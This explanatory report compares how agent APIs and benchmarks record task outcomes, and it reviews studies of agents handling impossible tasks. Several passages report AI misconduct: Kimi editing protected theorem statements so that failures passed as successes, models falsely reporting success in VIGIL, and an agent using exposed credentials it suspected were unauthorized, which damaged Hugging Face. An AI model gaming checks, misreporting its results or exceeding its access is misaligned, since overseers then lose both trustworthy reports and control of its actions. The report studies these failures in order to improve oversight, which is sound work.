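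Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines COMPLETED as finishing successfully and FAILED as finishing with an error. Neither definition clearly fits an agent that is asked for a refund and finds that the shop's policy doesn't allow it, because the agent made no error but the customer got no refund. One developer might choose FAILED, another REJECTED, and a third COMPLETED with an explanation in the message. An overseer who receives tasks from all three can't compare their success rates.

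The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools on other servers. When a tool call takes a long time, the server can return a task for the application to check on later. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* gives each task one of five statuses: working, input_required, completed, failed or cancelled. A task counts as completed even if the tool returned an error. The failed status is for errors in JSON-RPC, the protocol's message format. So if a refund tool runs and reports that the bank declined the payment, the task is marked completed.

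The documentation for version 1 of the Model Context Protocol's C# toolkit has the opposite rule, which counts a tool call that returned an error as failed. The Agentic AI Foundation dates the newer task design to protocol version 2026-07-28. A company that switched from the C# rule to the newer one could count fewer failed tasks even though its tools worked no better.

The newer rule is reasonable because it separates whether the server handled the request from whether the tool succeeded. But it works only if the calling program reads both fields, and a developer who sees "completed" may not think to look for an error. "Failed" is also somewhat ambiguous, because a server may mark a task as failed once its allotted lifetime has passed.

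### Error codes with retry advice

H Company, whose agents operate web browsers and desktops, publishes advice on retrying for each of its five error codes:

| Code | Meaning | Retry? |
|---|---|---|
| environment_error | The browser or desktop failed to start, or crashed | Yes, without changes |
| no_answer | The agent used up its steps or time, or stopped without an answer | Yes, with a higher budget or a narrower task |
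| answer_validation | No answer matched the required format | Maybe, with a simpler format |
| timeout | The session went over its maximum time | Yes, with more time or a smaller task |
| internal | An unexpected fault in the platform | Yes, once |

This is more useful than a bare "failed", and H Company tells developers to act on the code rather than the wording of the message, which avoids the weakness in Z3's repair. But the no_answer code covers both agents that ran out of resources and agents that gave up. A higher budget makes sense for an agent that used all its steps, but a program that keeps raising the budget for one that gave up with steps left would repeat Z3's original mistake.

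The advice on environment_error suits tasks that only read information, such as H Company's example of looking up a laptop's price. If the agent was buying the laptop, retrying the task unchanged could result in a second order.

H Company also has the agent assess its own work when it gives a final answer. The agent reports success, partial, infeasible (the task can't be done as specified) or blocked (something like a login page or a missing permission stopped it). In its documentation, the company calls this a self-assessment and "not a verified ground truth", and recommends checking the answer itself when the stakes are high.

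None of the four outcomes means "I couldn't find a way, but there may be one". If an agent searches for an order by name and by email without finding it, the nearest value is "infeasible", although the search hasn't shown that the task is impossible. H Company says "infeasible" usually means that retrying is pointless, and its sample code stops when it receives that value. Code that followed this example would turn away a customer whose order was in an older database.

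### The values side by side

The table leaves out values for work still in progress and stop_sequence, whose meaning depends on the string the developer chose. A dash means the list has no separate value for that ending.

| Software and version | Finished by its own account | Finished and checked | Resource exhausted | Gave up | Task impossible | Refused or not permitted | Waiting for a person | Stopped from outside | Software error |
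|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Messages API (late 2026) | end_turn | – | max_tokens, model_context_window_exceeded, pause_turn | – | – | refusal | – | – | HTTP errors |
| OpenAI, Responses API (late 2026) | completed | – | incomplete: max_output_tokens or max_messages | – | – | incomplete: content_filter | – | cancelled; incomplete: steered | failed |
| OpenAI, Agents API (beta, agents=v1) | completed | – | – | – | – | – | requires_action | cancelled | failed |
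| OpenAI, Agents SDK (undated) | final output | – | MaxTurnsExceeded, ToolTimeoutError | – | – | InputGuardrailTripwireTriggered, OutputGuardrailTripwireTriggered | pause for approval | – | ModelBehaviorError, UserError |
| Agent2Agent (version 1) | COMPLETED | – | – | – | – | REJECTED | INPUT_REQUIRED, AUTH_REQUIRED | CANCELED | FAILED |
| Model Context Protocol, Tasks (2026-07-28) | completed | – | – | – | – | – | input_required | cancelled | failed |
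| H Company (undated) | success, partial | – | timeout, no_answer | no_answer | infeasible | blocked | – | – | environment_error, internal, answer_validation |

Some entries fit their column only loosely. The Agents API's requires_action, for instance, means the agent needs a function result or a connection to its working environment, which a program can often supply without a person. A2A uses the spelling "canceled" and the others use "cancelled", so a program that collects statuses from several platforms can't simply compare the words.

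The "Finished and checked" column is empty in every row. A general platform can't fill it because it has no test of success like a prover's input file or SWE-smith's tests.

The columns for giving up and for impossible tasks are also nearly empty. Their only entries are H Company's no_answer and infeasible, one ambiguous and the other unchecked. TPTP recommends three values for a prover without an answer, Timeout, GaveUp and Error. Agent platforms have rough equivalents of Timeout and Error but almost none of GaveUp. As with provers, a harness can't supply GaveUp by itself, so the agent has to report it.

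Developers can add the missing values themselves. The Responses API can make the model's output follow a format the developer specifies, which could include a status field with a fixed list of values. The agent would then have to pick a value from the list, but it might still pick the wrong one.

### What agents need that provers do not

A model may decline a task it could process, which a theorem prover doesn't do. The SZS status Inappropriate means that a prover is unable to process the problem. In Anthropic's interface, the refusal value comes from safety classifiers, programs that screen for prohibited content, and a second field names the policy category. Anthropic says that another Claude model will usually respond to the same request. A refusal therefore gives no information about whether the task is possible or how much work it needs, unlike the other unsuccessful endings. If a second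 model then answers and the harness records only the last stop reason, the overseer will see end_turn and won't learn that the first model refused.

A program can also miss a refusal if it checks only the status. The Responses API reports a refusal as a type of content inside the model's message, not as a status.

Strands Agents, another toolkit, divides this group more finely, with separate stop reasons for a refusal, filtered content and a guardrail (a rule that halts the model's output). The separate reasons help a developer work out whose rule stopped the agent, and so whom to ask about changing it.

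Missing permission is a different problem, because someone can often grant it. Under the 2025 A2A specification, an agent that needs more credentials partway through a task should move the task to the auth-required state and describe what it needs. The task stays open while someone supplies the credentials. H Company's "blocked" also covers missing permissions, but the agent reports the obstacle with its final answer, after it has stopped work.

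Agents also need a separate status value for requests for clarification, which theorem provers never make. Both protocols have a state for required input, and Strands has a stop reason called interrupt for the same purpose. In a second guide, *Running agents*, OpenAI distinguishes failures, such as reaching a turn limit, from expected pauses for human approval, and tells developers to resume a paused run from its saved state rather than start a new turn. But a run pauses this way only if the developer has set up an approval step. If the model asks its question in the text of a reply, the SDK treats the question as the final output.

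The most serious gap is that none of the lists in the table has a value for side effects. A prover that stops halfway leaves behind only some output, but an agent may already have sent an email, deleted a file or moved money.

Cancelling a run can make this worse. MCP requires the server only to acknowledge a cancellation request. The server may carry on, and the task may still end as completed. The application doesn't have to check again after sending the request, so it could record a refund as cancelled when the customer has received the money.

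OpenAI has a monitoring system that can stop an agent suspected of misreading the user's instructions. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system reviews actions while the agent continues to work, so an action may be complete before the system flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo it. A field that marks the request as paused shows only that the system registered a block, not that the agent stopped. The program receives the code misalignment_policy_violation and should not retry automatically. Someone should compare the agent's actions with the intended work and review any changes it made.

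This advice conflicts with H Company's rule that a program should treat any code it doesn't recognize like "internal" and retry once. The rule is convenient when the code means a temporary fault. For agents that can change things, it would be safer to have a person look at any unfamiliar code before the program retries.

OpenAI's Agents API protects against one kind of duplicate. The developer attaches a unique key to each message and reuses it when resending the message after a dropped connection, so the same message shouldn't start the work twice. The key doesn't prevent duplicate work when an employee sees an unfinished refund and writes a new request. To find out whether the first run paid the customer, the employee has to read the saved list of tool calls or check the payment system.

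## Trials in which agents chose their own status

Few agent platforms have a status for giving up or for an impossible task, but in several trials since late 2025, researchers have given agents a fixed list of final statuses that includes such options. The most informative trial comes from program verification, where a computer can check part of what the agents report.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems for the proof assistant Lean. The audit found that half of the benchmark's reference answers were faulty. It found these faults largely because agents had a way to report them.

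### Two specifications of one function

Each CLEVER problem describes in English what a function should do. The agent first turns the description into a formal specification, a statement in Lean of which outputs are correct for each input. The agent doesn't yet see CLEVER's own reference specification. A fresh copy of the agent then receives both specifications and has to prove them equivalent, meaning that any function that satisfies one also satisfies the other. In two further tasks, agents write the function and prove that it meets a specification.

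The equivalence proof may be impossible, because two specifications can fit the same description without being equivalent. Suppose the description asks for a function that keeps the positive numbers in a list. One specification requires the result to contain the list's positive numbers, and the other also requires them to stay in their original order. For the list 3, −1, 2, the first accepts both "3, 2" and "2, 3", but the second accepts only "3, 2". Both specifications fit the description, which doesn't mention order. Two of CLEVER's problems led to disagreements of this kind.

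In other problems, the reference is wrong. The reference for problem 50 requires that the input consist of letters *and* that the output be correct, when it should require a correct output only *if* the input consists of letters. No output can satisfy the reference for an input such as "7". Anyone can check this one case, and it is enough to prove that no function meets the reference.

In earlier experiments, Claude Code, a coding agent, had pointed out errors like these in its prose replies. For the audit, Sosso and colleagues asked agents to end each task with one value from a list:

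| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| OK | The task is complete and the code compiles with no gaps |
| FAIL | The agent could not complete the task |
| ISSUE | The task is impossible because of a bug or a wrong assumption |
| MISMATCH | The specifications differ, but both are valid readings of the description |

The prompt required rigorous arguments for ISSUE and MISMATCH. On the equivalence task, ISSUE meant that at least one specification contradicted the description or the test cases. OK and FAIL correspond roughly to Theorem and GaveUp in the SZS ontology. MISMATCH has no SZS counterpart, because a prover never receives an ambiguous English description.

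### Three agents and a cross-check

Sosso and colleagues tested three combinations of model and agent software: Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's Codex CLI, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with OpenHands. Newer models have since outperformed all three. Each agent had one attempt per task, with a time limit of one hour for Claude and GPT-5.4 and four hours for Kimi, which ran more slowly on a local cluster. If an agent ran out of time, the harness recorded a timeout.

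The researchers compared the agents' statuses with the verdicts of CLEVER's harness on the tasks it could score. The solutions that passed were the same ones the agents had marked OK, with two exceptions. A faulty test case blocked one correct solution, and one successful run was recorded as a timeout. For the remaining tasks, the researchers checked the OK solutions with Lean and found discrepancies in three runs, all caused by faulty test cases.

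This cross-check helps confirm reports of OK but is little help in judging reports of ISSUE. If an agent reports ISSUE and its solution doesn't pass, the harness gives the same verdict whether the agent found a real error or got stuck and blamed the benchmark.

The OK statuses might have been less reliable if Kimi's edits had gone unchecked. In early runs, Kimi often changed parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. The researchers therefore had Kimi's harness restore those parts and send Kimi back to work before asking for a status. If Kimi kept breaking the rules after three retries, or kept replying with something that was not on the list, the harness recorded FAIL, so some of Kimi's FAILs were not its own choice.

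### What the 102 failures were

In Claude's first run on the equivalence task, the harness accepted 59 of the 161 solutions. A pass-or-fail score would show 102 failures, but the statuses and a follow-up analysis divide them up:

| Ending | Problems | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| OK | 59 | Accept the proof |
| ISSUE, error in the reference | 66 | Repair the reference |
| MISMATCH | 22 | Clarify the description |
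| ISSUE, error in Claude's specification | 9 | Have Claude rewrite it |
| ISSUE, errors in both | 1 | Repair both |
| Timeout | 4 | Allow more time |

At most four of the 102 cases were failures to find a proof that existed. In the other 98, Claude argued that the two specifications were not equivalent, so there was nothing to prove. Ten of those 98 involved a mistake Claude had made earlier, when writing the specification. Claude never reported FAIL in this run.

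The status Claude chose didn't show which specification was at fault, so the researchers had Claude work that out afterwards from the solutions and run records. ISSUE was too broad for this task, because an error in the benchmark and an error by the agent need different repairs by different people. Separate values for the two would have made the follow-up analysis unnecessary.

For a second run, the researchers gave Claude guidelines on writing specifications, along with example uses and test cases. The number of problems in which Claude's own specification contained an error fell from 10 to 2, while mismatches rose from 22 to 31. Claude was apparently writing sounder specifications that more often differed from the reference. The improvement is uncertain because Claude was the main judge of its own specifications, and its later attempts to prove functions correct sometimes exposed defects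 that it had missed on the equivalence task. A pass-or-fail score would have shown only a slight decline, from 59 accepted solutions to 56.

Sosso and colleagues' charts count FAILs and timeouts together, so they don't show whether an agent gave up or ran out of time. Across five rounds of proving tasks, 59 of GPT-5.4's 805 attempts fell into this combined category, and all 59 were FAILs because none of its proving attempts reached the time limit. A typical proving attempt by Claude cost $1.17, while one that ran until the timeout cost about $11, so an agent that correctly reports an impossible task early can save a good deal of money.

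### How well the diagnoses held up

The researchers merged Claude's three runs on the equivalence task into one verdict per problem and inspected the results by hand. They sent their findings to the CLEVER team, which accepted all of them and is correcting the benchmark. The findings were 80 faulty references, 13 mismatches, and 4 problems made infeasible by parts that agents could not change.

This is strong confirmation, since the people who agreed that these were errors had made them. But someone had already argued for each error before they reviewed it, and the references that passed the audit may contain others.

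The published counts show that Claude blamed the reference in 67 problems in the first run, including the one with errors in both specifications. All 67 are among the 80 that CLEVER accepted as faulty, so these diagnoses were very reliable, though they missed the other 13.

MISMATCH was less reliable. Of the 80 problems whose references the audit found sound, 58 ended in OK in the first run and 12 in MISMATCH. That run had 22 mismatches in total, so the other 10 must have been on problems that the audit counted as faulty. In problem 105, for example, the reference would accept a function that wrongly drops duplicates. Claude reported a mismatch in the first run and an error in the reference in the second. Anyone who had acted on the first report might have clarified the description and left the faulty reference in place.

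The other two agents' statuses were not used in the merged verdicts, so they provide a partly independent check. The audit counted 81 problems as faulty, including one with a faulty helper function. GPT-5.4 marked the reference as faulty in 76 of them and Kimi in 62. GPT-5.4 also marked eight references as faulty that the audit considered sound, five of them in problems the audit classed as mismatches. All three agents reported a mismatch for only 8 of the 13 mismatch problems. They agreed fairly well on whether a reference was faulty, but less well on whether a difference was an error or a matter of interpretation.

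Even an OK that passes the harness can mean very little. CLEVER's equivalence theorem has this form, where P and Q are the two specifications, f is any function and x is any input:

for every f, (P holds for every x) if and only if (Q holds for every x)

A theorem stating that a function f satisfies P if and only if it satisfies Q is true when no function can satisfy either property, because both sides are then false for every f. Claude proved two such equivalences. The agents had no status code like TPTP's ContradictoryAxioms to flag these cases, so they reported OK.

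ISSUE also has a weakness, because it covers tasks that may be very hard but not impossible. A correctness proof for problem 123 would essentially require proving the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The audit counts the problem as infeasible because the conjecture is open, but the problem's SZS status would be Open, since nobody has shown that a proof is impossible.

The published counts include a handful of statuses that the researchers changed for technical reasons, such as when an agent had answered only in prose. They kept a record of these changes. The tasks also suited this kind of reporting unusually well, because both specifications were in a formal language and a single input could often prove an error. An agent that believes a refund is impossible can rarely give such a short argument.

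### Specific codes for web tasks

WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a site for software projects. Some of its tasks can't be done, and in the original version an agent could pass these by answering "N/A", even if it had hardly looked.

*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a revision of all 812 tasks. Agents now have to report SUCCESS or a specific error. ServiceNow's *Agent Response Schema* gives the meanings of the error codes:

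| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| NOT_FOUND_ERROR | The search matched nothing |
| ACTION_NOT_ALLOWED_ERROR | The platform doesn't support the action |
| PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR | The agent lacks authorization |
| DATA_VALIDATION_ERROR | Some input is missing or has the wrong format |
| UNKNOWN_ERROR | Something unexpected happened, such as a website being unreachable |

The agent chooses the code, and it passes an impossible task only if its code exactly matches the one that the benchmark expects.

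El hattami and colleagues report that the revision reduced false negatives (correct runs that the benchmark marks as wrong) by about 11% for the one baseline agent they evaluated. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports such errors in the original WebArena, where an audit of 23 failed runs found that five of the verdicts were wrong.

But the 11% figure is almost no evidence about the effect of the status codes, because the revision also clarified instructions, repaired faulty checks and replaced crude text matching, any of which could have reduced false negatives. The codes are mainly meant to prevent false positives, in which an agent passes without having earned it. Measuring whether they do would require running the same agents on the same impossible tasks, both with "N/A" and with the specific codes, and checking how many of the passes followed an adequate search.

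### How often a guess would succeed

ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* argues that specific error codes discourage guessing. It offers the intuition that a naive guess among M codes should be right about 1 time in M, or 20% of the time with five codes.

An agent that picks one of M codes at random will be right 1 time in M on average, whatever the mix of tasks. An agent can do better by always choosing the most common code. If a benchmark has 40 impossible tasks and the expected code for 30 of them is NOT_FOUND_ERROR, an agent that always reports NOT_FOUND_ERROR will pass 75% of the tasks. Its success rate falls to 1 in M only if all the codes are equally common. They probably aren't, since UNKNOWN_ERROR is meant for faults in the test environment and may never be the expected answer. If it never is, and the other four codes are equally common, always reporting the same one of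 those four would succeed 25% of the time.

ServiceNow has published the tasks, so anyone can count the expected codes and work out what a constant answer would score.

Unlike in ProoVer, there is also no penalty for a wrong guess. It scores zero, like any other failure, so an agent stuck on a task can only gain by reporting the most common error.

### A true diagnosis or the expected label

Exact matching rewards agents for choosing the same code as the people who labeled the tasks, even when their label is wrong. One of ServiceNow's examples reports ACTION_NOT_ALLOWED_ERROR with the explanation that a billing page "is disabled for this role". Under ServiceNow's definitions, that looks more like PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR, because the platform has a billing page but this user isn't allowed to open it. An agent that followed the definitions could therefore be marked wrong. The difference also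 matters to the overseer, who may be able to grant a permission but can't add a missing feature.

ServiceNow describes NOT_FOUND_ERROR as meaning that the item doesn't exist, but tells agents to use it when a search finds no match. This is like a theorem prover reporting CounterSatisfiable for every search that ends without a proof.

Agents sometimes give up on tasks that can be done. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark, includes a task in which the agent has to publish a page called "my summer vacation". Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, concluded that the page did not exist and stopped. Other agents found the page and published it.

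The mistake was easy to detect because the task was possible. If the page really had been missing, the agent would have reported the right code and received full credit after the same superficial search. One of ServiceNow's example responses includes evidence of a more thorough search, that the agent found nothing "after checking all 5 pages of results", but in an optional field that the scoring ignores. WebArena-Verified already records the pages that the agent's browser requests, so the organizers could improve the check by listing, for each impossible task, the pages an agent must open before it may report NOT_FOUND_ERROR.

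The list has no code for a run that exhausts its budget. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* notes that an agent may reach its step limit while it happens to be on the right page. The original benchmark would have passed that run, but the new one prevents the false pass by requiring an explicit SUCCESS. UNKNOWN_ERROR would be a poor substitute for the missing code, because ServiceNow uses it to separate faults in the test environment from failures by the agent.

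In one case from WebArena-Pro, an agent gathered the data for a sales order and filled in the form, but reached its limit of 50 steps before saving. The screen still showed "Not Saved". A few more steps might have been enough, but an overseer could not learn that from any error code on ServiceNow's list.

Not all newer benchmarks have adopted specific codes. *LoWAgent* (October 2026), a multilingual benchmark for web agents, still requires "N/A" for every task that can't be done.

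### Reporting from a simulated house

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can judge the result of their own actions. Its benchmark, VIGIL, places an agent in a simulated house and gives it a task such as turning on a lamp. The agent sees only what a camera at its position would show, and nothing confirms whether an action worked. To end the task, it must choose one of eight statuses: success, fail, unsafe, invalid, on, off, open or closed. The last four are for tasks in which the agent only reports the state of an object. If the agent runs out of steps before choosing a status, the harness records that there was no report.

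Chen and colleagues scored the state of the house separately from the agent's report. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of 1,000 tasks. But Doubao reached the goal and reported it correctly in 37.1% of tasks, compared with 17.4% for InternVL. InternVL often continued until it ran out of steps, even after it had completed the task.

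Other models reported success too readily. GPT-5.4 falsely reported success in 54.0% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, in 69.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.6%. For each of the ten models studied in detail, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent may have misjudged the situation or used "success" as a default way to end the task. Better cameras or sensors would help only if the agent had misjudged the situation.

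RoboBrain2.5-4B scored zero on the tasks that asked about an object's state, although it had the object in view at the end of 94.4% of them. It always answered from the wrong list, giving "success" or "fail" instead of "on" or "open", so the score doesn't show whether it had recognized the object's state.

VIGIL has values for giving up ("fail") and for an impossible task ("invalid"), but it doesn't test whether agents can tell these apart. In tasks with a goal, the scoring rule counts "fail", "unsafe" or "invalid" as a truthful report if the agent has not reached the goal. Chen and colleagues had checked in the simulator that these tasks were solvable, so an agent that declared one impossible would be wrong, but its report would still count as truthful if it had not reached the goal. An honest "fail" doesn't add to the main score, which requires the agent to reach the goal, and only keeps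 the agent's rate of false reports down.

### When agents leave the status out

Requiring a status creates a new way for a run to fail. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes a harness that relied on status markers the model had to write as it worked. Missing markers ended 22.7% of the runs, typically while the agent was still clarifying the task, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. The paper concludes that a model's own reports are useful evidence, but that a harness shouldn't rely on them alone when it can derive the same information from its own record of events.

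Some developers now write down when an agent may use a status, much as the designers of provers did. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a tool that an agent uses to mark its goal as "complete" or "blocked". The agent may choose "blocked" only if the same obstacle has recurred over consecutive turns and it can't make meaningful progress. It may not do so merely because the work is hard, slow or uncertain, or because clarification would help. If someone resumes a blocked goal, the count starts again.

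This rule should stop some agents from giving up too early, and a harness could check part of it by comparing the obstacles the agent reported on each turn. But the rule tests persistence, while the CLEVER audit required an argument. The rule would allow an agent to report "blocked" after repeating the same flawed search and missing the same page each time.

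## How often agents miss or misreport an impossible task

An agent given an impossible task may keep working on it or report success anyway. It may also report that a possible task is impossible. Researchers have to count these two kinds of error separately, because an agent could avoid the first kind by refusing every task, or the second by never giving up.

### Building tasks that no agent can do

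To count how often agents miss or misreport an impossible task, researchers need tasks they know to be impossible, and repeated failure doesn't prove that a task is. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 command-line tasks that no agent had solved. Of these, 78 have a working reference solution and no visible fault in the test setup, so they are possible even though every agent failed. The other 47 need repair, exclusion or more evidence.

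Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, started instead with tasks that agents could do and took away the tools they needed. Their method, FeasiGen, uses tasks from four existing benchmarks in which the agent has a fixed list of tools. Three models attempt each task, and FeasiGen records which tools each successful run used. If T is the full list and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of tools used in three successful runs, then:

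C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃

T′ = T \ C

C contains the tools that every successful run used, and T′ is the tool list with those tools removed. Suppose three agents complete a refund. One finds the customer by name, another by email and the third by order number, but all three call the payment tool. FeasiGen would remove the payment tool and leave the others.

FeasiGen produced 1,036 tasks from an original 2,327. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were impossible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the removed tool's job. For example, FeasiGen had removed a dictionary but left a search engine. In two more, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up. An agent that carried on with one of these tasks may have been right.

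Three successful runs can't rule out a fourth way to do a task. In another benchmark, *HERA* (2026), reviewers therefore identify what blocks each impossible task and check whether any other permitted approach would satisfy the request. They also run a reference solution on a matching version of each task that can be completed.

### How often agents carry on

The false continue rate (FCR) is the share of impossible tasks on which an agent carries on instead of stopping:

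FCR = P(the agent treats the task as feasible | the task is infeasible)

Cheng and colleagues told each agent to assess the task before attempting it. If a required tool was missing, the agent had to reply only with STOP and a short reason. It was not allowed to fill the gap from its own knowledge or with unrelated tools. The nine models had false continue rates between 23.5% and 73.9%. The table shows five of these models.

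| Model | False continue rate | Success on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 44.7% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% |

The smallest Qwen model did almost as well as the largest on the original tasks but carried on with far more of the impossible ones. A buyer comparing only their success rates would miss this difference.

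These averages give each benchmark equal weight, including one with only 107 impossible tasks, where most models did very badly. Pooling all 1,036 tasks gives 21.5% for GPT-5.5 and 65.4% for Qwen3.5-9B.

In 91 of the 100 runs that the researchers examined by hand, the agent carried on by giving an answer without calling any of the required tools. Long struggles with the wrong tools were rare. The researchers suspect that models had memorized answers from the public benchmarks, and they report how many impossible tasks each model "correctly completed". But for all nine models, that count equals the number of tasks on which the model failed to stop, so it can't show how many of the answers were correct.

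In other runs, the agent may have noticed the problem but not reported it in the required form. The largest Qwen model carried on more often with reasoning mode on (44.7%) than off (40.0%). In the runs that differed, the replies with reasoning on tended to suggest outside services the user could try, while those with it off stated only that the model had no suitable tool. A person would probably understand either reply, but a program waiting for STOP could miss the one suggesting other services.

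Stopping early also saves money. GPT-5.5 used about 1,300 tokens on average when it stopped and 6,000 when it carried on. Across the nine models, carrying on cost 2.3 to 5.0 times as much as stopping.

### Judging a task before starting it

Cheng and colleagues also split the work between two models: a planner that breaks the task down and identifies the tools it needs, and an executor that calls them. They report that this reduced the average false continue rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. Those figures match a single comparison in their results, between DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5.5 as its planner. GPT-5.5 alone had a rate of 23.5%, so most of the improvement may have come from its being better at deciding whether to continue.

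It is more informative to compare each model alone with the same model as planner:

| Model judging the task | Alone | As planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6% to 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8% to 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 57.8% | 2.6% to 4.1% |

All four did better as planners, and the two that were worst alone became the best. The improvement could come from better judgment or excessive caution. The researchers ran the pairs only on impossible tasks, so a planner that rejected every request would have had a perfect rate of 0%. They also calculated a combined score for possible and impossible tasks, but for the possible ones they used the executor's success rate when it worked alone, which assumes the planner never stops a task that could be done.

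The results for single agents don't show how often agents make false stops either. Cheng and colleagues did run single agents on possible tasks, but they counted a false stop as a failure, just like an unsuccessful attempt. GPT-5.5 completed fewer of the original tasks than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and false stops might explain part of the gap.

Asking an agent to judge whether a task is possible before it acts works well when a tool is missing, because the agent can read the list of tools at the start. Other obstacles appear only later. For example, an agent handling a refund has to open the order to learn that it is 90 days old. *CURA* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, makes the early judgment provisional. Its planner can record a suspected problem in an `infeasible_reason` field, but it still writes a plan. The executor attempts the plan and confirms that the task is infeasible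 only if the attempt "truly can't succeed". This uses more tokens than stopping immediately, but a wrong first guess doesn't end the run.

### Noticing an obstacle without stopping

An agent may also recognize that a task is impossible and then fail to act on it. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, measured these steps separately. They altered command-line and online-shop tasks to create three kinds of obstacle:

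- Infeasible: something necessary is missing. The agent has to recover eleven records, but only five ever existed.
- Ambiguous: the requirements conflict or are incomplete. The customer wants to modify an item and also keep the order cancellable, which the shop's system doesn't allow.
- Trap: the problem appears only during the work. The agent opens an order and finds that it belongs to someone else.

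An agent running GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 altered command-line tasks (84.4%) but handled 26 of the 64 correctly (40.6%). To get credit, it had to name the obstacle, avoid inventing a result and write a file that declared the task abandoned and gave the right reason. In some of the 28 tasks where it identified the obstacle but got no credit, the agent may have stopped work but left out the file or given the wrong reason. An overseer who read the transcripts could have learned about the obstacle in more than twice as many tasks as one who relied on correct declarations.

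The researchers also required the agent to write the file itself. In one test, they let the harness inspect the agent's working environment and write the file instead. A check that looked only for a valid file would have passed 53 of the 64 tasks, although the agent had written none of the files. The harness's file may be enough for an overseer who wants to know only whether the task is possible, but it is not evidence of the agent's judgment.

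Traps were the hardest. All three versions of the harness scored zero on the 11 shop traps that the researchers had kept back for a final test. An agent that seems good at spotting missing tools may therefore do much worse when it has to discover the obstacle itself.

In the shop tasks, asking the agent once to reconsider led it to correct 57.9% of its wrong judgments about whether a task was possible and abandon only 2.5% of its correct ones. But it also led the agent to refuse 12 of 347 possible tasks that it had judged correctly at first. In command-line runs where the agent had failed to stop, asking it to reconsider never resulted in full credit.

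Agents that persist at impossible tasks have already caused damage outside tests. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports that such agents searched for workarounds and compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's own investigation, which found that an agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorized, but the activity continued.

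Even when an agent stops at the right time, its status may not show why. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, marks a run STOPPED when the agent had no safe way to finish and ended without causing harm. According to its documentation, this label doesn't show whether the agent considered safety, refused by reflex or met some other obstacle.

### Declaring a task impossible too early

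*Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite error in an agent that writes programs for simulated robots and revises them when they fail. The agent used Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on the researchers' own machines. In one task, the robot had to open a drawer. Its gripper missed the handle, but the control software reported only that the gripper had closed. The agent concluded that the drawer was mechanically blocked, and a coordinating agent then used this conclusion to close another task involving the same drawer.

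The researchers ran the agent on the full set of tasks twice and read its reports on 60 of them. It declared an average of 21.0 of these tasks impossible per run. They counted 19.5 of those declarations as false, because the same model had reached at least 80% success on the task in some run or setup.

The remaining declarations were almost certainly wrong too. Only two of the 60 tasks never reached 80%: pushing a plate to the front of a stove and opening a bottom drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 97.0% and 99.4% on the ten-task groups that include them, so it must have succeeded at each of the two at least 70% of the time. The agent had therefore declared about a third of the tasks impossible when all of them were possible.

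Telling the agent to keep trying rarely helped. For seven tasks it had never solved, the researchers removed or rewrote the claims of impossibility in its notes and required it to try three distinct strategies. The agent mostly tried variations of its original approach and succeeded in 9 of 350 test runs. When they gave it strategies written by Opus 5.5, it succeeded in 342 of 350.

Better evidence about each action helped more. Sun and colleagues gave the agent a log based on the robot's own readings and its depth camera. After a failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the log recorded that the jaws had closed to 4.0 millimeters with nothing between them, and that the nearest surface was 2.6 centimeters farther ahead. Each line was labeled as a robot reading, a camera observation or an inference, so the agent could see what its diagnosis was based on.

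With both the log and a stricter rule for saving lessons from earlier tasks, false declarations fell from 19.5 to 8.5 of the 60 tasks, and the success rate on a larger set of 80 tasks rose from 63.4% to 78.3%. With the stricter rule alone, false declarations fell only to 16, so most of the reduction seems to have come from the log.

These results come from one small model in simulation. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 wrongly gave up much less often. On 45 command-line tasks that could be completed, it did so 4.4% of the time with one version of the harness and 0.7% with another.

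### Reporting success anyway

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) counts false successes using existing coding tasks whose tests have been changed to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while one test requires it to reject 7, so a correct function fails. The prompt tells the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it finds a faulty one. If the agent's code passes anyway, the agent must have taken a shortcut.

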